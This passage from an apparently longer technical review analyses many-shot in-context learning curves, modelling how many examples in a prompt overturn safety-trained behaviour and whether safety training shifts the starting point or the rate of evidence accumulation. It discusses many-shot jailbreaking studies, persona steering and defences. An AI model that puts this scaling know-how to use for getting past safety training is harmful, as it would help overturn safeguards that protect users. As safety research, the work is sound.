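They also propose that the starting point, b, depends on how complicated the new behaviour is. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a network, in which each word could be followed only by its neighbours. One network was a 4×4 grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, and the other was a ring of 16 words, which takes 64. The fitted b was lower for the grid, as they predicted, but this is a single comparison, and any other difference between grids and rings could explain it. If they are right, b reflects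 more than suppression by training, because an unfamiliar, complicated behaviour would start low even in a model not trained against it.

The second assumption, a lasting difference between the hypotheses, fails if the evidence from each example shrinks too fast. If the nth example adds 0.5/n, the worked case needs about 91,000 examples. If it adds 0.5/n^1.5, the total never exceeds 1.31 and so never reaches the crossover. This could happen because the "old behaviour" is a family of hypotheses. One member might be "these are somebody else's answers, and mine are different", which predicts the examples as well as the new behaviour does but gives the old answer to the final question. As examples accumulate, this member comes to hold most of the family's probability, and further examples no longer distinguish the old behaviour from the new.

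The evidence is weakest for the assumption that models update as Bayesians. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof by Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary prompts. Besides the failures of the martingale property, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* reports that models' uncertainty does not change with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and it rejects the Bayesian hypothesis. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that models infer structure and, in parallel, simply copy recent patterns.

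More recently, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities as evidence arrived, in games of 20 Questions and in invented problems about classifying proteins. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler protein problems, and they came close in problems with no exact solution when they could run code. Stating a probability is a different task from producing an answer that reflects one, so these results bear only indirectly on many-shot curves. They do suggest testing whether letting a model reason before it answers reduces d, which should happen if the discount comes from faulty updating but not if it comes from redundant examples.

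The formula can hold without Bayes' rule, because any mechanism that raises the log-odds in proportion to a power of N, even one that only copies patterns, produces the same curve. A good fit therefore can't establish that a model is Bayesian, and violations of Bayes' rule elsewhere don't show that the formula is wrong.

### What would refute the account

Three adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves, so the formula should be tested on data that was not used in the fit. Suppose that the log-odds are −6 with no examples, −4 with 16 and −2 with 64. Quadrupling the examples has doubled the evidence, from 2 to 4, so d is 0.5, γ is 0.5, and the crossover N* should be at 144 examples. The probability at 64 examples is still only 12%, so the formula is predicting the crossover before it appears in the data. A crossover at 80 or 400 would be strong evidence against the formula.

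The width of the transition provides another check on the formula. The number of examples needed to reach 90% divided by the number needed to reach 10% depends on b and d but not on γ. For b = −6, this ratio is 2.2 without a discount and 4.6 with d = 0.5. If individual prompts switched within a few examples at around N = 144, the formula would be wrong about those prompts, even if it fitted their average.

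Additivity is also testable. If an intervention changes only the starting point, b, it should shift the log-odds by the same amount at every N. For instance, lowering b from −6 to −8.3 should reduce the probability after 144 examples from 50% to 9%. If the shift varied with N, the intervention must also have changed γ or d. Whether safety training does this is an empirical question.

The most consequential observation would be an evidence rate of zero for some behaviour. The log-odds would stay at b however long the prompt, and no number of examples would overturn the disposition. Wurgaft and colleagues note a similar limit in their training equation, where the crossover time can approach infinity as the two strategies' predictions become alike. A zero rate would be consistent with the log-odds equation, which becomes a flat line, but it would refute the claim that enough examples can overturn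 any trained disposition. It would also show that Wolf and colleagues' third condition fails for that behaviour.

No experiment can prove that the rate is exactly zero, but it can set an upper limit. If 1,000 examples raise the log-odds by less than 0.1, a behaviour that starts at −6 needs more than 60,000 examples to reach zero with d = 0, and more than 3.6 million with d = 0.5. Log-odds that rose at first and then levelled off below zero would be stronger evidence against the formula, because under it they keep rising without limit for any d below 1. Log-odds that fell as supporting examples accumulated would also be stronger evidence against it, because no positive γ allows them to fall.

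## Do measured learning curves have the predicted shape?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the log-odds equation on five questionnaires. Three cover the "dark triad" of personality traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), and two cover nihilistic beliefs, including the earlier example that life has no meaning. They measured the probability of the persona's answer at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, averaging over 100 random lists of examples at each length. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

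They also steered the model's internal activity while it read the prompt. The equation then had to use the same few constants to predict the combined effect of examples and steering, which is harder than fitting a single curve.

### Steering as a shift in the starting point

The researchers find a steering vector by giving the model each question twice, once with the persona's answer and once with the opposite answer. They record the activity of one layer each time and average the difference over many questions. Adding this vector, multiplied by a magnitude m, to the same layer pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

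The equation treats steering as a change in the starting point, b. Suppose the log-odds depend linearly on the layer's activity v, so that they equal w·v plus a constant, where w is a fixed set of weights. Adding m times the steering vector s changes the log-odds by m(w·s). This product does not depend on v, so the change is the same whatever the prompt contains and however long it is. Writing a for w·s gives

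log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−d)

N*(m) = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−d))

In the earlier worked case, with b = −6, γ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the crossover is at 144 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 64, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 256. On a plot against √N, steering shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape.

The measurements agreed well with these predictions. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The correlation was also 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, although it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for positive traits such as openness, which the model already shows by default.

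Steering acts as a simple shift only within limits. At large magnitudes, the probability of the persona's answer drifts towards 50%, even after a long list of examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini.

The most informative result is that the two effects add, which suggests that steering changes b but not γ or d. However, additivity does not test how the evidence grows with N, because any formula of the form b + a·m + g(N) is additive, whatever the function g.

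Besides fitting averages, Bigelow and colleagues chose questionnaires on which the whole transition occurs within 128 examples. Their results therefore do not show how common such transitions are, or whether the equation holds for dispositions that take thousands of examples to overturn.

### The earlier power law

An earlier study described the curves with a different formula. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured the negative log-probability of a response, or its surprise. Surprise is zero for a certain response, 0.69 for one with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. They found that the average surprise after n examples follows

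Cn^(−r) + K

where r is the *power-law slope* and K is the level that the surprise approaches in very long prompts. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. A slope of 0.5 means that quadrupling the number of examples halves the surprise.

The researchers first found this power law in responses that safety training discourages. They also tested the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0 on six question-answering datasets covering logic, trivia and common sense. The power law held for these harmless tasks too, so it is not limited to behaviours that training has suppressed.

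The formula gives infinite surprise at n = 0, so Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded power law, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−r) + K, which starts at a finite value and approaches a power law when n is much larger than the constant n_c. It described short prompts better, but they acknowledge that this may be because it has an extra constant.

The estimated slope may depend on the formula used to fit it. With the simple power law, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often had steeper slopes. But for an older family of models, a version of the bounded law that used the same slope for every model size accurately fitted two harmless datasets. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only a reason to be cautious about interpreting a slope.

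Anil and colleagues also showed that a power law can arise without any accumulation of evidence. In their simplified network, one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, averages all the examples with equal weight. This average settles at a fixed value, whereas a sum of evidence keeps growing with the number of examples. The average of n random examples differs from the true average by an error whose variance shrinks as 1/n. After the rest of the network processes this average, the expected probability approaches its limit as 1/n, a power law with a slope of 1. Attention to the marker that opens the text can have the same effect, because the marker's share of attention also shrinks roughly as 1/n.

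### Two claims called "power law"

Anil's team and Bigelow's team both tested models on yes-or-no questions about psychopathy. Anil's team reported that surprise follows a power law in N. Bigelow's team reported an S-shaped curve in which the total evidence follows a power law, N^(1−d). These claims have very different consequences for long prompts.

If the log-odds of the new behaviour are L, its surprise is ln(1 + e^(−L)), which is close to e^(−L) once L is above about 3. If every example counts equally, L is b + γN, and the surprise becomes

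e^(−b) · e^(−γN)

This is an exponential decline, in which each further example removes the same fraction of the remaining surprise. With a discount on later examples it becomes

e^(−b) · exp(−γN^(1−d))

This curve, a stretched exponential, eventually falls faster than any power law, as explained earlier. For the surprise to equal CN^(−r), the log-odds must be

L = r·ln N − ln C

The evidence then grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the prompt adds the same amount. The nth example contributes about r/n, which is the discount A/n^d with d = 1.

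The table gives the surprise for three invented curves that all cross over at 16 examples. Their log-odds are −4 + N/4, −4 + √N and 2·ln(N/16).

| Examples | Evidence grows as N | Evidence grows as √N | Evidence grows as ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| 256 | 9 × 10^−27 | 0.000006 | 0.0039 |
| 1,024 | 4 × 10^−110 | 7 × 10^−13 | 0.00024 |

Only the last column follows a power law, falling about 16-fold with each quadrupling of the prompt after the crossover.

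The last two columns are hard to tell apart on a plot of probabilities. At the prompt lengths Bigelow and colleagues used, the two curves never differ by more than about six percentage points, and their correlation is above 0.99. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve with a predictable position, but it can't show whether the evidence grows as a power of N or as the logarithm of N. The curves differ most clearly in the tail, where the probability is already close to 100%.

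The two formulas also become nearly indistinguishable as d approaches 1. With d at 0.95, N^0.05 is almost linear in ln N over any practical range, so a large γ and a very negative b can closely approximate a power law in surprise. An estimate of d close to 1 would suggest that the evidence grows logarithmically.

### A Bayesian law and three rivals

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* compares four formulas on the same data. Its own law applies Bayes' rule to a set of possible tasks. With two tasks, suppose that the one that produced the examples gives each answer a probability of P₊ and the other gives it P₋, and that their initial weights are ρ₊ and ρ₋. After n examples, the log-odds of the right task are

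ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + κn · ln(P₊/P₋)

where κ is the efficiency coefficient mentioned earlier. If w is the resulting probability of the right task, the model gives the next answer a probability of

w·P₊ + (1−w)·P₋

In the notation of the log-odds equation, b = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋), γ = κ·ln(P₊/P₋) and d = 0. P₋ and P₊ act as a floor and a ceiling.

The alternatives to the Bayesian law are the power law, the bounded power law and a "logistic" law in which the surprise is C/(1 + (n/n_c)^r) + K. This last law is a logistic function of log n, not of n, so its tail is also a power law. The Bayesian law approaches its ceiling exponentially, so the comparison partly tests whether the tail is exponential or a power law.

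The researchers first trained small transformers on the synthetic text that Xie and colleagues had designed, which here mixed five random text generators in equal proportions. They measured each law's typical error in predicting the probability of the right answer, as a fraction of the average probability. In one test they fitted each law to the whole learning curve, and in the other they fitted it to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest.

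| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, with no shared constants | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The logistic law fits the whole curve best, but only by a tiny margin. The laws differ much more in how well they predict, and the Bayesian law does best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. It still did best when the researchers changed the training schedule.

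The last row weakens the case that the law predicts well because it follows Bayes' rule. The successful version assumes that each task gives the same probability to answers from all the other tasks, which cuts the number of constants from 31 to 16. Without this restriction, the law is just as Bayesian but predicts worse than any of its rivals. A different way of sharing constants gave an error of 0.060, barely better than the power law. Good predictions depended on a well-chosen simplification as well as on the form of the law.

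A better argument for the Bayesian law is that its fitted constants were consistent with what they are meant to represent. The initial weights were noisy but roughly equal, matching the known proportions of the training text, and κ generally rose when examples were longer and so carried more information. A power law's constants can't be checked this way because they have no known true values.

The differences mostly disappeared in real language models. The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and a safety dataset. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences were not statistically significant. Because other laws fit as well as the Bayesian law, the researchers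 do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

They also left out the last 10% of each model's context window (the maximum length of text it can process), because many models perform worse near the end. All four laws predict that performance improves or levels off, so none could describe such a decline.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* argues that the averaging network of Anil and colleagues cannot be the real mechanism, because laws with finite limits at both ends fit real models better than the simple power law. The differences in fit are so small that they only weakly support this argument. The averaging network's prediction also applies only to long prompts, so a poor fit at the start of the curve is not evidence against it.

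### Power laws that come from averaging

Averaged data can follow a power law even if no single question does. Psychologists found this problem in practice curves, which record how people improve at a task. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that in 2000 Heathcote and colleagues reanalysed 40 data sets from 475 people. An exponential described learning better than a power law for more than 80% of individuals, but averaging biased the result towards the power law. The same pattern appeared in the forgetting paper's own data on memory for balance. The power law's error was 31% larger than the exponential's when the curves were fitted to individuals, but the difference was negligible in a single fit to all 921 data points.

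The mathematics is short. Suppose that the surprise on each question falls as e^(−γN), but that γ varies between questions. Let it follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape k and scale θ. Its density is

γ^(k−1) · e^(−γ/θ) / (Γ(k)·θ^k)

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is kθ. To average over the questions, multiply e^(−γN) by this density and integrate over all γ from zero upwards:

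average = 1/(Γ(k)·θ^k) · ∫ γ^(k−1) · e^(−γ(N + 1/θ)) dγ

The integral of γ^(k−1)·e^(−cγ) is Γ(k)/c^k. Here c is N + 1/θ, or (1 + θN)/θ, so Γ(k) and θ^k cancel and leave

average = (1 + θN)^(−k)

For long prompts this is a power law with slope k, even though each question follows an exponential. It is also exactly the bounded power law of Anil and colleagues, with n_c = 1/θ, r = k and K = 0. They introduced that formula because it fitted well, but it is also what one would expect from a mixture of exponentials.

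Murre and Chessa (2009), in *Spurious Power Laws of Learning and Forgetting*, gave this derivation for human learning. In their simulations, averaging over more learners made a misleading power law more likely, while following the learners for longer made it less likely. For realistic numbers of learners, a power law explained more than 98.5% of the variance, even though every simulated learner followed an exponential. A 2011 follow-up, *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, notes that only gamma-distributed rates give exactly this formula. Rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or distributed as half of a bell curve starting at zero, soon give almost the same curve, so an averaged curve reveals little about how the rates vary.

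The derivation assumes that surprise falls exponentially from the first example. A suppressed behaviour must first reach its crossover, but the result still holds with this delay. Suppose every question starts at b = −6, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with k = 1 and a mean of 0.5. A question with the average rate crosses over at 12 examples, and after 100 its surprise is about e^(−44). But the average surprise over all questions is still 0.38 after 100 examples and 0.039 after 1,000, close to a power law with a slope of 1. Nearly all of it comes from questions that have not yet crossed over, which make up 11% of all questions after 100 examples and 1.2% after 1,000.

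More recent work has found the same effect in language models that make repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that t attempts all fail is (1−p)^t, which falls exponentially with t. Yet the average over many problems follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 maths problems. On each problem, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially, as expected. The power law came from a few problems with extremely low success rates.

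They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with slope c if and only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(c−1). For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after t attempts is exactly 1/(t+1). If no problem has a success rate below some positive minimum, the average eventually falls exponentially.

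These results are not direct evidence about in-context learning, because a model learns nothing between independent attempts. But the same mathematics and a method for testing it apply to in-context learning, with evidence rates in place of success rates. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the slope from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the averaged curve. For in-context learning, a researcher could estimate γ for each question, calculate the slope implied by the distribution of those estimates, and compare it with the slope of the averaged curve. A match would be strong evidence that averaging produces the power law.

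In a mixture of exponentials, the slope measures how much the rates vary relative to their mean, with a smaller k meaning more variation. Anil and colleagues interpret the slope as the speed of in-context learning, but halving every question's evidence rate would double the number of examples needed and raise the curve without changing its slope. An unchanged slope after safety training would therefore not show that training had left the evidence rates unchanged.

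The shape of the curve also depends on which quantity is averaged. Anil and colleagues averaged the surprise, while Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability. If the probability is 99% for half of the questions and 1% for the other half, the average probability is 50%, which corresponds to a surprise of 0.69, but the average surprise is 2.31. Averaging the surprise gives more weight to questions that have not switched, so it makes a slow tail more visible.

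### How far the shape can identify the mechanism

Several processes can produce an averaged power law, and some of them look different on a single question.

| Process | Surprise on one question | Average over many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in which examples count equally | Exponential | Power law with slope k, if enough questions have rates near zero |
| Sum with a discount | Stretched exponential | Power law with slope k(1−d), under the same condition |
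| Evidence that grows as ln N | Power law | Power law if all questions have the same slope, otherwise a slower decline |
| Average over examples | Approaches a fixed limit as 1/N, averaged over lists of examples | Also approaches its limit as 1/N |

The entries for averages follow from the same derivation. With a discount, N becomes N^(1−d), and the average becomes (1 + θN^(1−d))^(−k). If each question follows a power law with its own slope, ln N replaces N, and the average falls as (1 + θ·ln N)^(−k), more slowly than any power law. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) also covers individual power functions.

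An averaged curve therefore cannot show whether examples count equally, and even its slope depends on both the discount and the variation between questions. Curves for single questions are much more informative if the answer is a single token. The surprise of a longer answer is the sum of the surprise of each token, and if each token's surprise falls exponentially at its own rate, the sum can resemble a power law even on one prompt. Murre and Chessa make a similar point about human memory, where a single item may have many features that people learn at different rates.

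The prompts also need to extend well past the crossover. Between 128 and 1,024 examples, the log-odds rise by 20.7 on the √N curve in the earlier table and by 4.2 on the ln N curve. But a model that gives stray answers 0.1% of the time never exceeds log-odds of 6.9, which can hide this difference. The most useful measurements therefore lie between the crossover and the point where the curve flattens.

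Even a perfect curve for one question would show only how the log-odds grow with N when all the examples agree. A saturating curve, for instance, could come from averaging the examples or from adding up increasingly redundant evidence. Varying the mix of supporting and contrary examples distinguishes adding from averaging more directly. A list with 9 supporting examples and 1 contrary one has the same average as a list with 90 and 10, but if every example carries equal weight, the second list has ten times the net evidence.

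## Does safety training move the starting point or the rate of accumulation?

Safety training could suppress a behaviour by lowering its starting point, b, so that the log-odds must rise further to reach the threshold. It could also lower the evidence rate, γ, so that each example adds less. Lowering the starting point delays the crossover but can't prevent it as long as the rate is positive, whereas reducing the rate to zero does prevent it.

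The length of the delay depends on how the evidence grows. In the table below, the first two columns use the earlier worked case, with b = −6 and γ = 0.5. The last column uses a power law in surprise with a slope of 1, which also crosses over at 144 examples. Its log-odds are r·ln N − ln C, where −ln C (the log-odds after one example) acts as the starting point and r as the rate.

| Examples needed to reach even odds | Evidence grows as N | Evidence grows as √N | Evidence grows as ln N |
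|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| Initial odds ten times lower | 17 | 276 | 1,440 |
| Initial odds a thousand times lower | 26 | 667 | 144,000 |
| Rate halved | 24 | 576 | 20,736 |
| Rate zero | Never | Never | Never |

Under the power law, a lower starting point multiplies N* instead of adding to it. If training divides the odds by m, N* grows by a factor of m^(1/r). With a slope of 0.5, a tenfold reduction in the odds delays the crossover by a factor of 100, which may put it beyond the longest prompt the model can read. Anil and colleagues accept that such a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But by the same formula, anything that restores a little of the lost probability removes much of the delay.

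The position of the crossover, N*, is not enough to determine which constant has changed. In the log-odds formula, N* depends only on the ratio of b to γ, so doubling the initial distance to zero delays the crossover exactly as much as halving the rate. Training may also multiply all the log-odds by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does. The behaviour then starts out much rarer, but N* does not change because b and γ grow in proportion. To tell these changes apart, a researcher has to measure both the log-odds without examples and how fast they climb.

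### Claude models during training

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while they trained 2023 Claude models with two standard methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-word prediction on examples of the desired behaviour. *Reinforcement learning* has the model write responses and adjusts the weights to favour those that score higher. The intercept, or height, of the power-law line reflects how improbable the harmful response is without examples in the prompt.

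With ordinary training dialogues, both methods raised the intercept and neither reduced the slope. The harmful response started out less probable, but additional examples still raised its probability at about the same rate.

The researchers then targeted long prompts by fine-tuning a model to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples, and tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose again, while the slope barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model, had the same effect, even when these prompts made up a larger share of the training mix. Training did not noticeably raise K, the surprise that remains in very long prompts. A high enough K would also have prevented the crossover. Anil and colleagues concluded that this kind of training "merely delayed" the harmful responses.

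The slope fell to zero when the examples in the prompt were harmless. The model had already learned to answer harmlessly, so the examples made no difference. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a behaviour has become the default or that examples have lost their influence.

The data do not establish that safety training changes b and leaves γ alone. If averaging over questions produces the power law, lowering every question's evidence rate by the same factor also raises the intercept without changing the slope, as explained earlier. The surprise is also measured over a whole response, and it exceeded 100 for insulting answers and 500 for deceptive ones. A choice between complying and refusing that starts at log-odds of −6 contributes only about 6 of this. Most of the rest probably comes from the many ways to word an answer, so the slope may mainly measure how quickly the model picks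 up the style of the examples.

Sharpening is a less likely explanation for the higher intercept. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme, which raises the surprise of any unlikely response, but Anil's team tested this and ruled it out as the main cause.

### Why a fixed penalty would leave the rate alone

The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers one reason to expect a shift in the starting point. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, use a known result about the best possible solution to this problem. It multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(q/β), where q is the output's expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For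 a choice between two behaviours, this gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (q_new − q_old)/β

Suppose the new behaviour always earns one unit of reward less than the old one, whatever the prompt contains. The log-odds then fall by 1/β at every N, which lowers b and leaves the rate unchanged. If β is 0.1, the starting point in the worked case falls from −6 to −16. The crossover moves from 12 examples to 32 if every example counts equally, and from 144 to 1,024 if the evidence grows as √N. The rate would fall only if the difference in reward widened as the examples accumulated.

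This derivation describes an ideal solution, and a real network may not reach it on prompts unlike those in its training. It also can't explain why supervised fine-tuning left the slope of the Claude models unchanged, since that method has no such penalty. According to Li's team, most current training recipes set β to zero. If so, the derivation gives no reason to expect newer models to behave like those of 2023.

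Li's team also found that a network can mostly stop using information without losing it. They trained small transformers to track two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them on a task in which only one mattered. After fine-tuning, the part of the other variable that still helped to predict the next token was 98% as easy to read from the network's activity as before, but the network's decisions responded to that variable only 15% as strongly. Evidence could lose most of its influence in the same way, so a low rate of accumulation after training would not imply that the model had forgotten the behaviour.

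### Small models with known tasks

The Bayesian law described earlier has separate constants for the starting point and the rate, so fitting it before and after training can show which has moved. The rate, κ·ln(P₊/P₋), depends on what the model has learned about the right task, because P₊ is the probability that this task gives to each answer. If training reduces P₊ from 0.8 to 0.4 while P₋, the rival task's probability, stays at 0.1, the rate falls by a third and the ceiling on the final probability halves. The rate reaches zero when P₊ equals P₋, because the examples then favour neither task.

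*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* applied this test to its small transformers trained on text from five random generators. It fine-tuned them on text from one generator, using 1% to 100% as much data as in the original training. Smaller amounts mainly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly to the favoured generator once the data passed a certain amount. Larger networks needed more data for this shift. With enough data, P₊ for the other four generators also fell, so heavier training did affect the rate.

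They also tried *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Let R be the log of an output's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β·[R(preferred) − R(rejected)])

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. Because only the difference between the two terms matters, training can succeed by making both outputs less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. Something like this happened in the experiment. DPO reduced P₊ for all five generators, including the favoured one, and changed what the networks knew about each task more than supervised fine-tuning did.

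Every law fitted the tuned networks worse than the original ones. The typical error rose from about 0.03 to 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and to between 0.08 and 0.09 after DPO, growing with the amount of DPO. The estimates of the prior and P₊ are therefore least reliable for the most heavily trained networks, where a change in the rate would be easiest to find.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, avoided this problem by comparing networks with exact Bayesian calculations. Their small transformers predicted labels in sequences, a quarter of which followed a more complicated rule than the rest. The researchers then trained them for another 20,000 steps without that rule. The prior implied by the networks' predictions fell from 25% to about 4 in 100 million, a drop of 16 in log-odds. The networks still adopted the rule when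 the evidence supported it, only seven observations later than an ideal observer with the original prior. Their response to evidence closely matched that of an ideal observer with the new prior, which makes this the clearest case of training that changes b and leaves the rate intact.

In the same experiment, training with a different objective that rewarded the probability placed on the observed label multiplied the log-odds by eight to ten without changing the prior. This is the sharpening described above, which makes unlikely answers much rarer without moving the crossover.

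The separation was less clean in pretrained language models. Li's team lightly fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) on sequences without the complicated rule. This cut the implied prior from 35% to about 17%, but it also weakened the response to evidence by more than the new prior could explain. The result comes from one training run per condition, but it suggests that even light fine-tuning can reduce the weight a pretrained language model gives to evidence.

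### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* also compares Llama 3.1 8B Base with the Instruct version, which Meta post-trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On a set of harmful requests and three personality questionnaires, the fitted prior for the unsafe behaviour was lower in Instruct. But with enough examples, the weight of that behaviour levelled off at a high value in both versions. The researchers conclude that post-training changed the prior and not the model's knowledge of the tasks.

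They suggest this may be because post-training used too little compute relative to pretraining. Heavier fine-tuning did reduce P₊ in their small networks, which offers some support. If they are right, the result may not apply to models with much more post-training. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the Base model performed worse on long prompts, which makes its curves harder to fit.

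Instruction tuning can make examples less effective on harmless tasks too. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on tasks that require overriding the model's default predictions, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. On ordinary ability tests, where examples only bring out an ability the model already has, it reduced accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and improved it in 8.

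Sorensen's team suggest that instruction tuning may create "very strong priors", which would change b, but they also mention other possible causes. They averaged performance over different numbers of examples, so their results cannot be used to distinguish a lower starting point from a lower rate. Their own fine-tuning method, which trains a model on many sets of examples from varied sources, usually matched the base model's performance on these tasks. The loss therefore comes from particular training methods rather than post-training in general.

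Tests that present a single claim have the same limitation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models are generally at least as likely as instruction-tuned ones to go along with a statement that contradicts what they have learned, although Qwen3-8B is an exception. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models had more stable beliefs in 77.8% of matched comparisons. Either pattern could come from a change in b or in γ.

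Post-training can also increase the weight a model gives to some evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The ten heads that were strongest after tuning had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.051 in the base version. Selecting heads this way exaggerates the increase, but the effects of heads of this kind also tended to rise overall. Heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. The same training can therefore affect different kinds of evidence differently, so there may be no single rate of accumulation for it to raise or lower.

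### Can training flatten the slope?

The main evidence that safety training can change the rate of accumulation comes from Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, made up of harmless replies to long harmful prompts, ordinary conversations, and some number-sequence puzzles. They then measured how improbable harmful responses were under the model after up to 48 examples in the prompt, using two kinds of material from training and two new sets of harmful requests.

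Each slope is the change in the log of the average surprise per token when the number of examples doubles, so a negative slope means that more examples make the response more probable. Fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001, which is essentially flat. On the two new sets, the slopes after fine-tuning were 0.002 and 0.010. With the longest prompts, AI judges rated 96% to 100% of the tuned model's responses appropriate, compared with 3% to 79% before fine-tuning.

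The slope of 0.010 means that harmful examples made a harmful response slightly less probable. Neither a lower starting point nor a smaller positive rate of accumulation could produce this effect. In Bayesian terms, training had apparently changed what the examples were evidence for, so that the tuned model treated a long run of them as a reason to refuse.

Fine-tuning did not flatten every curve. The slope was still −0.011 on the harmful requests used in training, so fine-tuning only delayed harmful responses to them. Ackerman and Panickssery project that these responses would begin to appear at about 256 examples, which would require a prompt roughly four times as long as the model's context window.

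Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anil and colleagues to their more varied training data. With less varied data, the benefit did not extend beyond the kinds of prompt used in training. Prompt length may matter at least as much. Anil's team trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 49 harmful requests or 65 insults and never tested beyond 48. A model trained to refuse at every length in the test could produce a flat curve and still fail at 200 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change in longer prompts, but consider this unlikely because Anil's team saw no such change with hundreds of examples. Anil's team was studying models without a flattened slope, however, so their result is only limited evidence about models with one.

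A flat slope would be of little use if the model could no longer learn from examples. Anil and colleagues warned that it might be hard to protect a model without damaging in-context learning in general, if attacks rely on the same circuits. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle in which the model had to learn from up to 64 examples how to label a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The tuned model did as well as the original. This is evidence that training can reduce the rate for one behaviour and preserve it for another, although the training data included number puzzles, which may have helped.

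Comparable measurements are harder to get for the newest commercial models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company's filters rejected those prompts before the model could answer, so the result doesn't measure the model's starting point or evidence rate.

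## How many examples have different dispositions taken to flip?

Around 128 examples were enough to flip every model that Anil and colleagues tested on yes/no questionnaires about malign personality traits. The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. This is an upper limit on the crossover point, since some of the models may have switched much earlier. The personas that Bigelow and colleagues tested took fewer than 128 examples, while positive traits such as openness needed none.

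The number of examples needed also varies between questionnaires for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B needs more examples to cross over for narcissism than for the other four personas, and steering changes its narcissism answers less. Bigelow's team suggest that a weaker signal for narcissism explains both results. In the log-odds equation, this corresponds to a lower evidence rate γ and a smaller steering effect a. A lower starting point b would also delay the crossover, but it would not weaken the effect of steering on the log-odds.

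### Flipped labels

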